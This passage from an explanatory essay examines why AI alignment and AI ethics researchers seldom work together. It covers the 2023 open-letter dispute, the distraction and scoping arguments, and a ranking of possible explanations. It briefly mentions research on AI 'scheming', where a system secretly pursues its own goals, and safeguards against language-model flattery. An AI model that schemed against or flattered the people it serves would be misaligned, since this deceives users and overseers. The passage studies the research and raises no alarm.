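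The evidence is mixed on whether doubt about harm explains the lack of joint work. Such doubt clearly influenced some alignment researchers in 2019. But the results of the election research came out four years later and seem to have led to more experiments. Piccardi and colleagues, for instance, responded by changing one specific kind of post. Good evidence of harm also doesn't reliably bring the fields together. The health-cost study showed in 2019 that a proxy had disadvantaged Black patients, but it didn't lead to a joint research program with alignment researchers.

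### The public quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter concentrated on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. There was more public criticism after the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several AI companies had signed it.

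Roytburg and Miller call the main charge the distraction argument. It holds that focusing on extinction, an unlikely outcome, takes talent, money and attention away from harm that is already happening, much of it to marginalized people. Under this argument, justice for those people has to wait, perhaps forever, for someone to deal with a speculative threat.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore either kind. Other safety researchers objected to calling loss of control a distant problem, because they thought it could cause serious harm within a decade.

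Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a factual part of the dispute in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harm, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but it doesn't settle whether a philanthropist with a fixed budget, or a minister with time for one bill, has to choose between them.

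The opposite charge, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that ethics researchers often recommend things nobody can build. An engineer told that a model should be just or inclusive may not know what to change in its architecture or training. The complaint applies to some papers, but many fairness results are specific. Obermeyer and colleagues showed which label to replace, and justified representation gives an exact rule for choosing comments. "Human values" is at least as vague as "justice", and Stray and colleagues needed a long appendix to suggest ways to measure them. Some ethics recommendations also aren't meant for engineers. A right to contest a decision, for example, requires a change to an institution.

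Roytburg and Miller propose that the two arguments underlie the separation they measured, but they don't test this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed fewer than 1% of papers as confrontational, whereas open hostility should be common in the literature if the proposal were right. Safety and ethics researchers also worked largely apart before the quarrel began. The Stanford workshop and IASEAI's conferences came after its peak, although the proposal implies that the fields should have grown further apart after 2023.

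The argument may have done more damage than papers show, because much of it took place on social media, and someone insulted there may avoid the other field without writing about it. But researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed thought the communities' goals were compatible, and one said the hard part was finding the right experts to talk to. Most of these interviewees, though, came from a conference designed to mix the fields.

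The dispute over whether alignment research distracts from present harms is an especially poor explanation for the lack of shared work on proxy objectives. Using alignment methods to study a recommender that harms its users is work on a present harm. Engineers can also change the recommender's objective, weights and training data.

### The case for keeping the fields separate

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor more joint work but also give reasons to keep the fields partly separate. Separate communities can pursue different ideas without diluting them to reach agreement. Some of their disagreements reflect differences in values, which a merged field might hide behind a false consensus. A group that stays out of the dispute can also concentrate on its own technical problems and may be better able to protect its funding from political fights.

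Researchers in separate fields can also catch each other's mistakes. A paper described in Transformer warns that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, might repeat the errors of scientists who overestimated apes' use of language 50 years ago. One of its concerns is that the researchers were a small, close-knit group who already expected to find dangerous behavior. Researchers from other fields, who have different expectations, are more likely to question such findings.

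However, they can do that only if they read the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields which merely coexist tend to rediscover each other's ideas and neglect problems that fall between them. Something similar happened when OpenAI adopted safeguards against flattery for its language models, since recommender researchers had already proposed them for feeds. An interviewee in the study by Bo and colleagues wanted fields to keep their differences but examine them in a structured way, instead of reacting with love or hate. This position seems the most sensible one for proxy objectives. Fairness researchers have good reason to keep asking who bears the consequences of an error, and alignment researchers have good reason to keep asking what happens under strong optimization, but neither group loses anything by knowing the other's results.

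Few researchers seem to have chosen to keep the fields separate for these reasons. Most papers in each field never mention the other, let alone give a reason for the separation.

### Which explanations have the best evidence?

More than one of these explanations can be true. The first two below probably reinforce each other, because an experiment that needs both a platform's consent and a large grant is harder to start than one that needs only one of them.

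1. **Platform control** has the strongest evidence. Researchers have reported canceled projects, a regulator has found that X obstructed access, and a court has ordered it to stop in one case. But this accounts only for the shortage of work on feeds.
2. **Separate funders, careers and venues** come next. Their existence is well documented for AI safety, and they could explain separation on every subject, but their effect on collaboration is an inference.
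3. **The move to language models** has support from several researchers' careers and from the difference in cost. Nobody has measured it, and it can't explain the early years.
4. **Doubts about harm** certainly existed, and the election studies gave them a serious basis. The evidence that they kept researchers away comes mainly from one forum discussion.
5. **The 2023 quarrel** is well documented as an event but poorly supported as a cause, since the separation is older and few papers take part in the dispute.
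6. **A deliberate choice to stay separate** has the least evidence. There are good arguments for it, but little sign that they guided many people's decisions.
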